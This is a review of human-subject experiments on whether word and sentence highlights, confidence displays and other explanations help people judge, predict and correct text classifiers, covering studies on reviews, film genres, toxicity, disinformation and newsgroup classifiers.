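Seeing the model's prediction and confidence improved people's accuracy by 2.2 per cent on book reviews and 20.1 per cent on law questions, compared with people who had no help. On all three tasks, every group with help from the model achieved complementary performance. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the prediction and confidence alone, and no display was clearly better than another. The table gives the p-values.

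| Comparison | Beer | Books | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class against confidence alone | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| One class against two classes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive against confidence alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Expert against computed, both adaptive | 0.19 | 0.43 | – |

A small experiment can miss a useful effect and give a non-significant result, but that is unlikely for beer reviews, where each group had about 100 people. The published averages and spreads give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of one-class highlights that runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of less than one.

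### More agreement, right or wrong

On beer reviews, one-class highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Written explanations for the predicted answer had the same effect on law questions. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, as in the invented table.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, over-reliance was weaker when people saw highlights for both classes. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. If only the praise is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there and miss the criticism.

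The adaptive display made people less likely to agree with low-confidence predictions, as intended, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. One reason may be that 18 of the 25 low-confidence predictions in each set of reviews were right. Someone who became more suspicious of all 25 would have rejected more right predictions than wrong ones. To become more accurate, people had to work out which seven were wrong, and highlights for both classes aren't enough to identify them.

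Book reviews were an exception, with one-class highlights improving accuracy by 5 per cent when the classifier was wrong. Most people found the classifier's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing those mistakes. In a sample of participants' accounts, 30 per cent of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for law questions.

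The results for wrong predictions are less certain than the number of participants suggests, because they come from only eight reviews in each set and seven law questions. A hundred people per group is enough to measure reactions to those eight reviews quite precisely, but another eight reviews might give a different result.

The participants' accounts also suggest why highlights did not help them catch more mistakes. Of those who had explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, but only 5 per cent said they used them to check the model's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review. People also preferred the expert's phrases, although these did not improve their decisions. Among those who judged beer reviews, 53 per cent found the expert's adaptive explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for the computed ones.

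### Film genres, where highlights helped

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) reported a more favourable result in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. They asked 200 crowdworkers to read plot summaries of films that a system had assigned to two or three genres, and to decide whether all the genres were correct. Each person judged ten films with each of four displays. By design, the system was right about half of the films.

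The system had a separate logistic regression for each genre. A program chose the highlights by running each genre's classifier on each sentence alone. It highlighted a sentence only if the probability of the genre was above 0.5, and used a stronger colour for higher probabilities. Participants clicked on a genre to see its sentences.

The table shows the results. The shares of wrong predictions rejected are calculated from the published rates of agreement.

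| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 81.0% | 34% | 57.7% |
| With confidence | 82.0% | 33% | 57.7% |
| With highlighted sentences | 80.0% | 41% | 60.4% |
| With both | 83.1% | 41% | 62.2% |

Highlighted sentences and confidence together significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone, mainly because people rejected more wrong predictions. Highlighted sentences alone also improved accuracy, but not significantly. None of the displays changed the time per film, which was about 45 seconds.

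Highlights can help a reader spot a wrong prediction. In one case, the system wrongly assigned a film to the crime genre, and the most strongly highlighted sentence described an insurance agent with a problem. Qu and colleagues think the classifier probably reacted to the word "agent". A reader can tell that this sentence is poor evidence of a crime film without knowing how the classifier works.

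The gain was larger for some difficult genres. For films assigned to "period piece", accuracy rose from 38.1 per cent with the prediction alone to 51.9 per cent with both aids. This was the only genre tested where the displays' effect differed significantly from their effect on other films. The highlights may have helped people understand what the genre means.

Even with both aids, participants accepted about 59 per cent of the wrong predictions. The paper puts this figure at about 40 per cent, but that appears to be the share of accepted predictions that were wrong.

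### Why the two experiments differ

One explanation is that whole sentences are more useful than words. The word "agent" alone might look convincing, whereas a sentence about an insurance agent gives readers enough context to judge the evidence. However, the expert explanations in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues could mark a whole sentence and did not improve accuracy either, so sentences are not enough by themselves.

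More faithful highlights don't explain the difference either. The genre classifiers were linear, so a sentence's score came directly from the weights of its words, while LIME only approximates a neural network. But Bansal and colleagues also used a logistic regression in their pilot, chose highlights from its weights, and found no significant change in overall accuracy.

The number of mistakes probably matters more. Half of the genre predictions were wrong, compared with 16 per cent in the review tasks, so helping people reject wrong predictions had far more effect on overall accuracy in the genre task. If participants had accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates with a system that was right 84 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have been about 73.5 per cent with the prediction alone, 73.7 per cent with sentences and 76.4 per cent with both aids, all below the 84 per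 cent they would have reached by accepting every prediction.

The genre result is still realistic, because some real systems are wrong that often. The classifiers had F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.75 for 12 of the 16 genres, and lower scores for the other four. When a film is assigned three genres, the prediction also counts as wrong if any one of them is wrong.

The experiments also had different baselines. Bansal and colleagues compared highlights against a baseline that showed confidence, while the baseline in the genre study showed a prediction without confidence. Confidence alone did not improve accuracy on genres, so adding it to the baseline would not have removed the gain there. Confidence seems to have helped mainly by directing attention. When participants saw confidence as well as sentences, they spent more of their highlighting time on particular genres instead of dividing it evenly.

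The genre task also left more room for highlights to help, because people who saw only the predictions made the correct decision 57.7 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. Someone who reads a short beer review has already seen most of the evidence, but a reader of a long plot summary may not know which passage led to the label "mystery".

### Toxic comments and meaningless highlights

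Qu and colleagues report that in a 2020 study of toxic comment classifiers by Carton, Mei and Resnick, highlights made people more critical of the system and less likely to agree with it, but not more accurate. So highlights don't always increase acceptance. But being more suspicious of all predictions is no more useful than being more trusting of them, because people need to reject wrong predictions more often than right ones.

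Highlights in toxicity detection can be hard to interpret when the classifier is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes harmless comments that a classifier labelled toxic, where SHAP sometimes attributed the label mostly to a single swear word or piece of political jargon. A moderator who reads the whole comment may see from this highlight that the classifier ignored the context, but a hurried one may take the same word as proof that the comment is toxic.

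In the master's thesis *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) tested whether people notice meaningless explanations. The 327 participants acted as social media administrators and looked for offensive tweets with the help of a classifier. The classifier was 97, 76 or 3 per cent accurate and gave truthful explanations, nonsensical ones or none.

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Good explanations did not persuade people to trust the classifier that was almost always wrong. With the classifier that was 76 per cent accurate, people reported less trust and understanding when the explanations were nonsensical than when they were truthful. With the other two, the type of explanation made no difference to trust. People may therefore fail to notice nonsensical explanations when a system performs very well, and users of such a system are also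 the least likely to check the explanations closely.

Participants' reported trust did not match their behaviour. They reported the most trust in the 97 per cent accurate classifier when it gave no explanations, but were more willing to follow it when it gave meaningful explanations. When it gave none, they were even less willing to follow it than to follow a classifier that was right only 3 per cent of the time.

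That last result may be partly due to the measure, which was based on how often people changed a correct label to match the system's wrong one. With a classifier that is 97 per cent accurate, they rarely have the chance to do this. A questionnaire avoids this problem but doesn't show what people do when a prediction is wrong, so neither measure can replace counting how often people accept wrong predictions.

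### Crowdworkers and journalists judge the news

People with more knowledge of the subject may be harder to mislead. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight news items, saw a simulated AI system's rating, and then answered again. The system got two items wrong, rating one true story as false and one false story as true.

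Participants saw one of three versions. The basic version showed only the rating, another added highlights and a readability score, and the third added a short written explanation. The researchers chose the highlights by hand to mark claims worth checking and emotional language, so the study tests highlights that people find meaningful rather than any attribution method.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
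|---|---|
| System alone | 0.75 |
| Crowdworkers alone | 0.73 |
| Crowdworkers with the system | 0.82 |
| Journalists alone | 0.88 |
| Journalists with the system | 0.89 |

Crowdworkers and the system together performed better than either did alone (complementary performance), but the table combines results from all three versions of the system, so the explanations may not be the reason. Journalists did not improve significantly.

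Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written explanations (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that written explanations worked better, because each version had only eight to ten journalists and the test could easily have missed a real difference. The difference was also not significant in the basic version (p = 0.06). A direct comparison of crowdworkers across the three versions would have been more informative.

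The effect on trust is clearer. Crowdworkers trusted the system significantly more with highlights or written explanations than with the rating alone. Crowdworkers and journalists both agreed with the system less often on the two items it rated incorrectly, but crowdworkers still followed it more. The researchers report that written explanations in particular led to over-reliance among crowdworkers. The study included only two incorrect ratings, so it can't show how far this result generalizes.

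### Answers, images and reviews of the evidence

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested highlights on a different text task. Their 136 participants read a passage, a question and an answer supposedly from an AI system, and decided whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw highlights from integrated gradients or another attribution method, others saw passages that people had marked, and others saw written explanations or no explanation.

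Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. People found human highlights more helpful than computed ones, but those who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw its highlights had the highest average accuracy. A display that makes people doubtful has an advantage in a test where half of the answers are wrong.

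The ranking of the displays is uncertain because some groups had only about 15 people, each judging eight answers. Even if all judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such groups would be about six percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect large effects but not the small ones that Bansal and colleagues could rule out. The task was also question answering rather than classification, so a highlight could lead readers directly to the sentence they needed to check.

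Pafla and colleagues also cite a meta-review of experiments on explanations and classification. Only nine of hundreds of studies met its criteria, which included measuring how well people did without AI. Across these nine, adding explanations did not significantly improve performance over AI help alone. This agrees with the results for beer and book reviews, but an average over so few studies can't rule out benefits for a particular task.

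Evidence from other kinds of data should be considered separately. In the income and nutrition studies, the accuracy of people with help came within one or two percentage points of the model's, whereas the teams in the hotel-review studies fell more than 12 points short. Both pairs of studies show that people helped by a model more accurate than they are can fail to outperform it, but they don't show whether coloured words would work as well as explanations of tables or images.

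Highlights on images can also make mistakes look more acceptable. In one experiment in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people rated how correct a classifier's labels were. For one group of mislabelled images, the average rating rose from 2.83 to 3.04 when a box marked the feature behind the label. One image was labelled "lemon" instead of "pot pie", and the box drew attention to lemon pulp. Either label was plausible for that image, so people had some reason to find "lemon" more acceptable. The researchers formed this group after seeing how people rated the images, and the effect was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). The result is a reason to test whether highlighted words also make mistakes look more acceptable, but it doesn't show that they do.

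### When highlights have helped people catch errors

The genre study is the best evidence that highlights can help people reject wrong predictions. The system was often wrong, people tended to accept its answers anyway, and the highlights led them to sentences they could judge for themselves. People also had confidence figures showing which genres to check first. The study did not test these conditions separately, so it is unclear which are necessary for highlights to help.

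Highlights are also more likely to help when users know something the classifier doesn't. A reader can see that an insurance agent isn't evidence of a crime film, and most people could spot the classifier's mistakes on book reviews. If spotting a mistake requires an outside fact, a highlighted passage can show which claim to check but not whether it is true. The written explanations in the disinformation study could include such facts.

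Making users answer before they see the prediction might also reduce over-reliance. In the review tasks, participants saw the prediction first, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this kept them from judging the text independently. They suggest asking for the user's answer first, or explaining the prediction only when it differs from the user's answer. Either approach uses up some of the time the classifier was supposed to save.

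### What to measure before release

A trial should compare users who see highlights with users who see only the prediction and its confidence, because confidence is easy to display. It should also measure the accuracy of people alone and of the model alone on the same texts. If the model alone is more accurate than every group of users, the developer needs a reason other than accuracy to involve a person.

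As in a labelling pilot, the results should be split by whether the classifier was right. Detecting small differences on wrong predictions takes many judgements. Even with 800 independent judgements of wrong predictions per display, the difference between two displays has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the classifier is wrong 16 per cent of the time, an ordinary sample needs 5,000 judgements per display to include that many.

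A developer can reduce this number by including extra wrong predictions and then using the formula above to calculate accuracy at the classifier's real error rate. People may become suspicious if they notice how often the system is wrong, so a smaller trial with the usual share of mistakes is a useful check. The wrong predictions should come from many different texts, because even a large number of people judging the same few mistakes reveals little about how people would judge others.

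Recording people's answers before and after they see the prediction shows how the classifier influenced them. People rely on the classifier too much when they change a correct answer to match a wrong prediction, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite a correct prediction. If both answers are wrong and match the prediction, the person may have made the same mistake independently. Answering first may itself reduce over-reliance, so the trial should ask for a first answer only if the finished product will too, or test this procedure as a separate display.

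## Testing whether users can predict the model

A person who can predict a classifier's output, including its mistakes, knows when to distrust it. Researchers therefore use this ability, called simulatability, as a measure of understanding. In a forward simulation test, people see a new text and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see a text and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an edited version of the text.

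A person who has only seen "good" highlighted in green would probably predict wrongly how deleting it from "not good but moving" changes the classifier's output.

### How a test gives the answer away

Highlighted words can reveal a classifier's output to people who know nothing about the classifier. If "superb", "moving" and "charming" are highlighted in a review as the main evidence for the predicted class, people can answer "positive" without reading the review. Even if each output were decided by a coin toss, people would predict all of them correctly as long as the display highlighted three positive words for "positive" and three negative words for "negative". On new texts without highlights, they would predict only about half correctly.

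People can also score well by ignoring the classifier and judging the review themselves. If the classifier is 87 per cent accurate, someone who labels every review correctly will match its output 87 per cent of the time. If the test contains equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong predictions, the same person scores 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

### Highlights on the text to be predicted

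Nguyen asked crowdworkers to predict a neural network's output on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Each text was shown with highlights on the 10 or 20 words that scored highest for the class the network predicted. The table shows how often the workers' 15,300 answers matched the network's output.

| Highlighted words chosen by | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
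| Random choice | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The workers seem to have relied heavily on the highlights. The network classified 62 per cent of the film reviews in the test correctly, so a worker who labelled every review correctly would have matched its predictions 62 per cent of the time. Workers shown random highlights matched its predictions only 52 per cent of the time, although they could read the whole review.

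Good highlights were especially useful when the network was wrong. With ten words chosen by leave-one-out, workers predicted 81 per cent of its mistakes on film reviews, compared with 47 per cent for random words. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words chosen by gradients with random ones, workers' accuracy fell from 94 to 74 per cent on reviews that the network had correctly labelled positive. Workers therefore learned something from the words about each prediction. This design can't show whether they would have done better on the next review if it had been shown without highlights.

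Some highlights failed even at this easier task. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. It labelled a negative review positive partly because of those names, and most workers guessed the wrong label. In another case, the network classified a post from the atheism newsgroup as Christian because of words such as "thanks", "question" and "seminary". Workers could tell the post was about atheism and predicted that label. Nguyen suggests also showing evidence against the predicted class, or how often each word occurs in each class.

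Workers predicted the output more accurately when the highlights did well in deletion tests, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlations were at most 0.37, and the relationship was reversed for one group of newsgroup posts, so a developer can't use a deletion test as a substitute for asking people.

### Nine methods on three tasks

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine ways of choosing words or short phrases, two of them random. It used one neural network to classify Amazon reviews and another to classify scientific abstracts. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, while students and graduates in technical subjects judged the abstracts. A correct answer earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if they were unsure, and a wrong answer lost the same amount.

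In one task, people saw the highlights of a well-trained network and a worse one on the same text and chose the more reasonable network. On Amazon reviews, the best method averaged 0.07 points, which was not significantly better than random highlights. Lay users who saw three highlighted fragments from each network could not tell which network was better, although the F1 scores were 0.90 for the well-trained network and 0.81 for the worse one.

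In another task, which was closer to simulation, people guessed the class from the three top-scored fragments alone. LIME scored 0.69 on Amazon reviews, compared with 0.06 for random words. It scored almost as high, 0.64, on texts that the network had misclassified.

That last figure counts as a success because the participants predicted the network's output, but they did so because the words convinced them of the wrong class. The same words could mislead someone who had to decide whether to accept the prediction. The test also reveals the answer, since LIME selects words that favour the predicted class.

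In the remaining task, people saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and had to find the true class without seeing the text. They usually did well when the network was right and badly when it was wrong, so most average scores were close to zero. On Amazon reviews, LIME scored 0.02 overall and the best method scored 0.10. A method that conveys the prediction well may therefore not help people correct it.

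### Ten key words without the review

Vo and colleagues also withheld the text, asking 30 university students to judge the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten key words per review. The words came from AIM (the researchers' own system), LIME, or L2X (an earlier system that trains a network to select words). Students could answer "neutral" if they could not decide from the words.

| Method | Accuracy without neutral answers | Neutral answers | Accuracy if neutral answers count as wrong |
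|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | about 68% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. LIME ranks below L2X in that column because students more often found LIME's words uninformative. In separate measurements on film reviews, 37 per cent of the words LIME selected were function words or punctuation, compared with 8 per cent for AIM.

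The test used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the students could have answered correctly by recognizing sentiment, without understanding the classifier. The test also favours AIM, whose training rewards sets of words from which a network can recover the original prediction. The result supports using AIM to summarize a review's sentiment in a few words, which could help with labelling, but it provides little evidence about whether the students could have predicted the classifier's mistakes.

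### Testing on texts without explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a test to prevent these shortcuts. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them, and checked that they understood the explanations. The students predicted the output of either a neural network that classified one-sentence film reviews or one that used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

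The forward test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the output for 16 or 32 new examples without looking back at the first set.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new examples again, still without explanations for them.

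In the counterfactual test, students saw an example, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. The edit had a 50 per cent chance of changing the output.

Both tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each class, so knowing the true labels was not enough to predict the model's output. Students also had to answer every question, because an explanation that applied to very few texts could have looked good if they had answered only when it applied.

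Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as that the prediction is very likely when a certain word is present. The prototype method shows a similar example, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the output. The composite display combines LIME with the other three. The table gives the change in users' accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals, for both tests combined.

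| Explanation | Film reviews | p | Census records | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to +10.6) | 0.834 | +11.25 (+2.4 to +20.1) | 0.014 |
| Anchor | +1.71 (−7.7 to +11.1) | 0.704 | +5.01 (−3.6 to +13.6) | 0.234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to +13.4) | 0.421 | +1.68 (−8.4 to +11.8) | 0.711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to +11.3) | 0.756 | +5.27 (−4.8 to +15.4) | 0.271 |
| Composite | +3.80 (−7.3 to +14.9) | 0.486 | +0.33 (−10.0 to +10.6) | 0.952 |

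Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63 per cent of the time on film reviews and 71 per cent on census records. The intervals given here assume that the published interval figures are distances on either side of the average, because that reading fits the p-values.

The table shows a clear improvement only for LIME on census records. Even this result is uncertain, because ten comparisons have a fair chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 if none of the explanations work. With the two kinds of data combined, the prototype method also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points (p = 0.032), but not forward predictions.

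Two of the film sentences show when LIME's scores can help. The network labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave positive scores to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative score to "sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment", so a student could infer that the output would stay positive. With LIME or the prototype method, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

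LIME's scores were no help in predicting how an edit to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" would change the model's output. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the output changed from positive to negative. LIME had given every word it listed a score close to zero, and it could not have scored "devoid", which was not in the original sentence. Word scores describe the words in a text, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a new word.

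### What the result means for lay users

LIME may still be useful for film reviews, since the interval runs from a loss of almost nine points to a gain of ten. But the data make a very large benefit unlikely, such as the 30-point advantage that LIME had over random words when Nguyen highlighted the text to be predicted. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about ten times as many answers, or roughly 1,900 for LIME alone, from more students and on more reviews.

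The study also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice could have caused part of any improvement. But practice alone probably did not cause LIME's gain on census records, since students who saw prototype or composite explanations hardly improved on the same data.

Hase and Bansal required participants to have some background in computing or statistics because the explanations involved probabilities and other quantitative ideas, so the participants were not lay users. They presented each LIME explanation as a list of five words with numerical weights, a constant and their sum. People without that training would probably find such a list harder to use, so the study gives no reason to expect a benefit for them. The study did not test coloured words, which are easier to read but contain less information.

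The forward test also depended on memory, and some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. A moderator or cataloguer sees highlights all day and might learn more than the students did in one session, but that experience might also strengthen wrong ideas about the classifier.

Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system reached its output. LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, including film reviews, where it did not measurably improve students' predictions of the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The ratings therefore did not predict which explanations helped, although a modest relationship is possible. A developer who asks users only whether they like the highlights may choose a display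 that does not help them predict the model.

### Letting people edit the text

Predicting a label may be too hard a test of partial understanding. A person might know that a classifier reacts to "family" without being able to add up the effects of a hundred other words. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore also asked people to change the classifier's output.

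The study's participants were 173 crowdworkers, and its classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify about 60 per cent of such reviews correctly, compared with 88 per cent for a logistic regression and 90 per cent for BERT, a neural language model, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement of the reviews.

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they guessed the classifier's output and then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not alter the opinion of the hotel. After each edit, they saw the new prediction and confidence. During training, most groups also saw highlights, which changed with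 the text. No group saw highlights on the test reviews.

Four of the groups working with BERT each saw a different explanation. One saw LIME and another saw integrated gradients. The other two saw word weights from a linear "student" classifier, which the researchers had trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 additional hotel reviews. One of these two also saw the student's 20 strongest words for each class, which the researchers call global cue words.

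| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence in the test | Predictions reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Student's word weights and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. In the test, only the group with cue words was clearly better at editing. It lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations did (95 per cent interval 8.7 to 19.9). The student's weights alone gave a smaller advantage, which was not significant at the usual level. Integrated gradients helped while people could see the highlights, but not in the test.

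LIME failed even though participants followed its highlights. In the LIME group, 67 per cent of first substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, but changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words marked by integrated gradients or the student.

Cue words describe the whole model, so people can remember that a word suggests "fake" and apply that to the next review. About a fifth of the edits in this group involved cue words. The student model agreed with BERT on 88 per cent of the additional reviews, so its words were an imperfect but useful guide. Lay users who work with one classifier over time may learn more from a short list of typical words than from highlights on individual texts.

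The results for logistic regression are less favourable than the paper's text suggests. People who had seen its word weights lowered its confidence by 2.9 points more than those who had not, with an interval of −0.2 to 6.0. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 per cent level, but in their table it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Although the weights described this classifier exactly, seeing them did not improve people's guesses.

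This is probably because people can't add up many word scores in their heads. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which participants could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight, and a hotel review has far more than eight words.

### Language models in place of people

Tests on people are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability, of which only 128, or 0.7 per cent, included a study with people. The researchers searched for these studies by keyword, so they probably missed some. The total also includes papers whose explanations were never meant for lay users. Even if the true share were several times higher, most published methods would still lack direct evidence that they help anyone.

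Cost is one obstacle to testing with people, and researchers now often ask language models to do the predicting instead. The 2026 finding that self-explanations help observers predict a model's answers came from tests with language models as the observers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used language models as observers when it compared word-level explanations with sentences and self-explanations.

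Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5 mini a model's answer to one question in a pair, with and without an explanation of that answer, and had it predict the model's answer to the other question. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions.

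| Explanation | Change across the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Top evidence reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

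Single words were almost useless for predicting the model, and more fluent wording did not help. When the task is to answer questions about a passage, a word such as "1263" means little without its sentence. The result may not hold for film reviews, where "superb" is informative by itself.

Much of the gain from a model's step-by-step reasoning also appeared in predictions of other models' answers. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama-3's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Some of the reasoning may also have revealed the answer. In one published example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage does not mention that office.

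In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can do well in simulation tests without using the explanations. They asked four models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including ones for film reviews, news topics and emotions. Some prompts included LIME's word scores for example texts, others included written reasons or descriptions of patterns the classifier had learned, and some included no explanations.

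Scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets when the prompt contained only a task description and the class names. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor had to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. The language models apparently made the same errors on many of the same texts. Balancing right and wrong predictions therefore doesn't remove this shortcut completely.

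Explanations slightly raised the scores for three of the four models. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly worked less well. Telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Poché and colleagues conclude that predictions depend mainly on the language model's prior knowledge of the task, but they don't claim that the explanations have no effect.

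Replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1" makes it harder for predictors to solve the task directly, but an explanation can then raise their scores just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that gave only the real class name for each label. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every other explanation of the learned patterns. LIME's scores could rise for the same reason, because highlighting "superb" under "Class 1" suggests that the label means "positive".

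Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using several language models as predictors, and adding, for comparison, an explanation that reveals only the class names. These checks make the automated test harder to pass by shortcut. They don't show that people would respond the same way, which Hong and Roth also leave open. A developer can use language models to discard displays that don't improve predictions over a prompt without explanations, then test the remaining ones on the intended users with new, unhighlighted texts.

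## Letting users correct the model through its words

A user who finds that a classifier relies on the wrong word may want to correct the classifier. Some programs let users do this by editing the words that explain a prediction. The process has four steps:

1. The classifier labels a text, and the program shows the words that mattered most.
2. The user marks a word as irrelevant, or names one that should have mattered.
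3. The program adjusts the classifier.
4. The program shows the new predictions, and the user makes another correction, undoes the last one or stops.

### Removing an actor's name

In step 3, the program can either change a word's weight or remove the word and retrain the classifier. Suppose a logistic regression has learned to associate Clint Eastwood's name with positive film reviews. It labels the review "Clint Eastwood looks bored" positive, and a user marks "Clint" as irrelevant. The table shows the effect of different adjustments. The weights are invented, the bias is zero, and "looks" has zero weight.

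| Adjustment | Clint | Eastwood | bored | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 | +0.7 | 0.67 |
| Halve the weight | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Set the weight to zero | 0 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Remove "Clint" and retrain | – | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 | 0.65 |

If the classifier is retrained without "Clint", the problem comes back under "Eastwood". The two names nearly always occur together, so the learning algorithm gives "Eastwood" the weight that "Clint" used to have, and the user has to make a second correction. Setting the weight of "Clint" to zero without retraining avoids this, but the other weights may no longer suit a classifier without "Clint".

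A neural network has no single weight for "Clint". *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes the simple alternative of retraining such models on counterexamples. Here, a developer could add unfavourable reviews with Eastwood's name inserted and favourable ones with his name replaced.

### Cleaning up a newsgroup classifier

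Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether lay users could recognize and repair a classifier with this kind of fault. They had trained it to separate posts in a Christian newsgroup from those in an atheist one, but it relied partly on the names of frequent posters and on words from the message headers. "Posting", for example, occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheist group.

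The researchers trained a second classifier on the same data with many such words removed. They tested both classifiers on held-out posts and on 1,638 web pages about Christianity or atheism.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each person saw at most six posts, with up to six words per explanation. Of the four groups of 100 people, two saw words chosen by LIME, and two saw words from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

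For each method, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts that a program chose to cover the most important words without repetition. The program computes a word's importance as the square root of its total absolute score across all posts. It then repeatedly adds the post whose not-yet-covered words have the highest total importance.

All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, and the selected posts helped considerably. A 2016 summary of the work by Ribeiro and colleagues reports that people who saw LIME's words on selected posts chose correctly 89 per cent of the time. The crowdworkers who failed at a similar choice in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment had seen only one text at a time. The newsgroup classifier's fault was also easier to see, because anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

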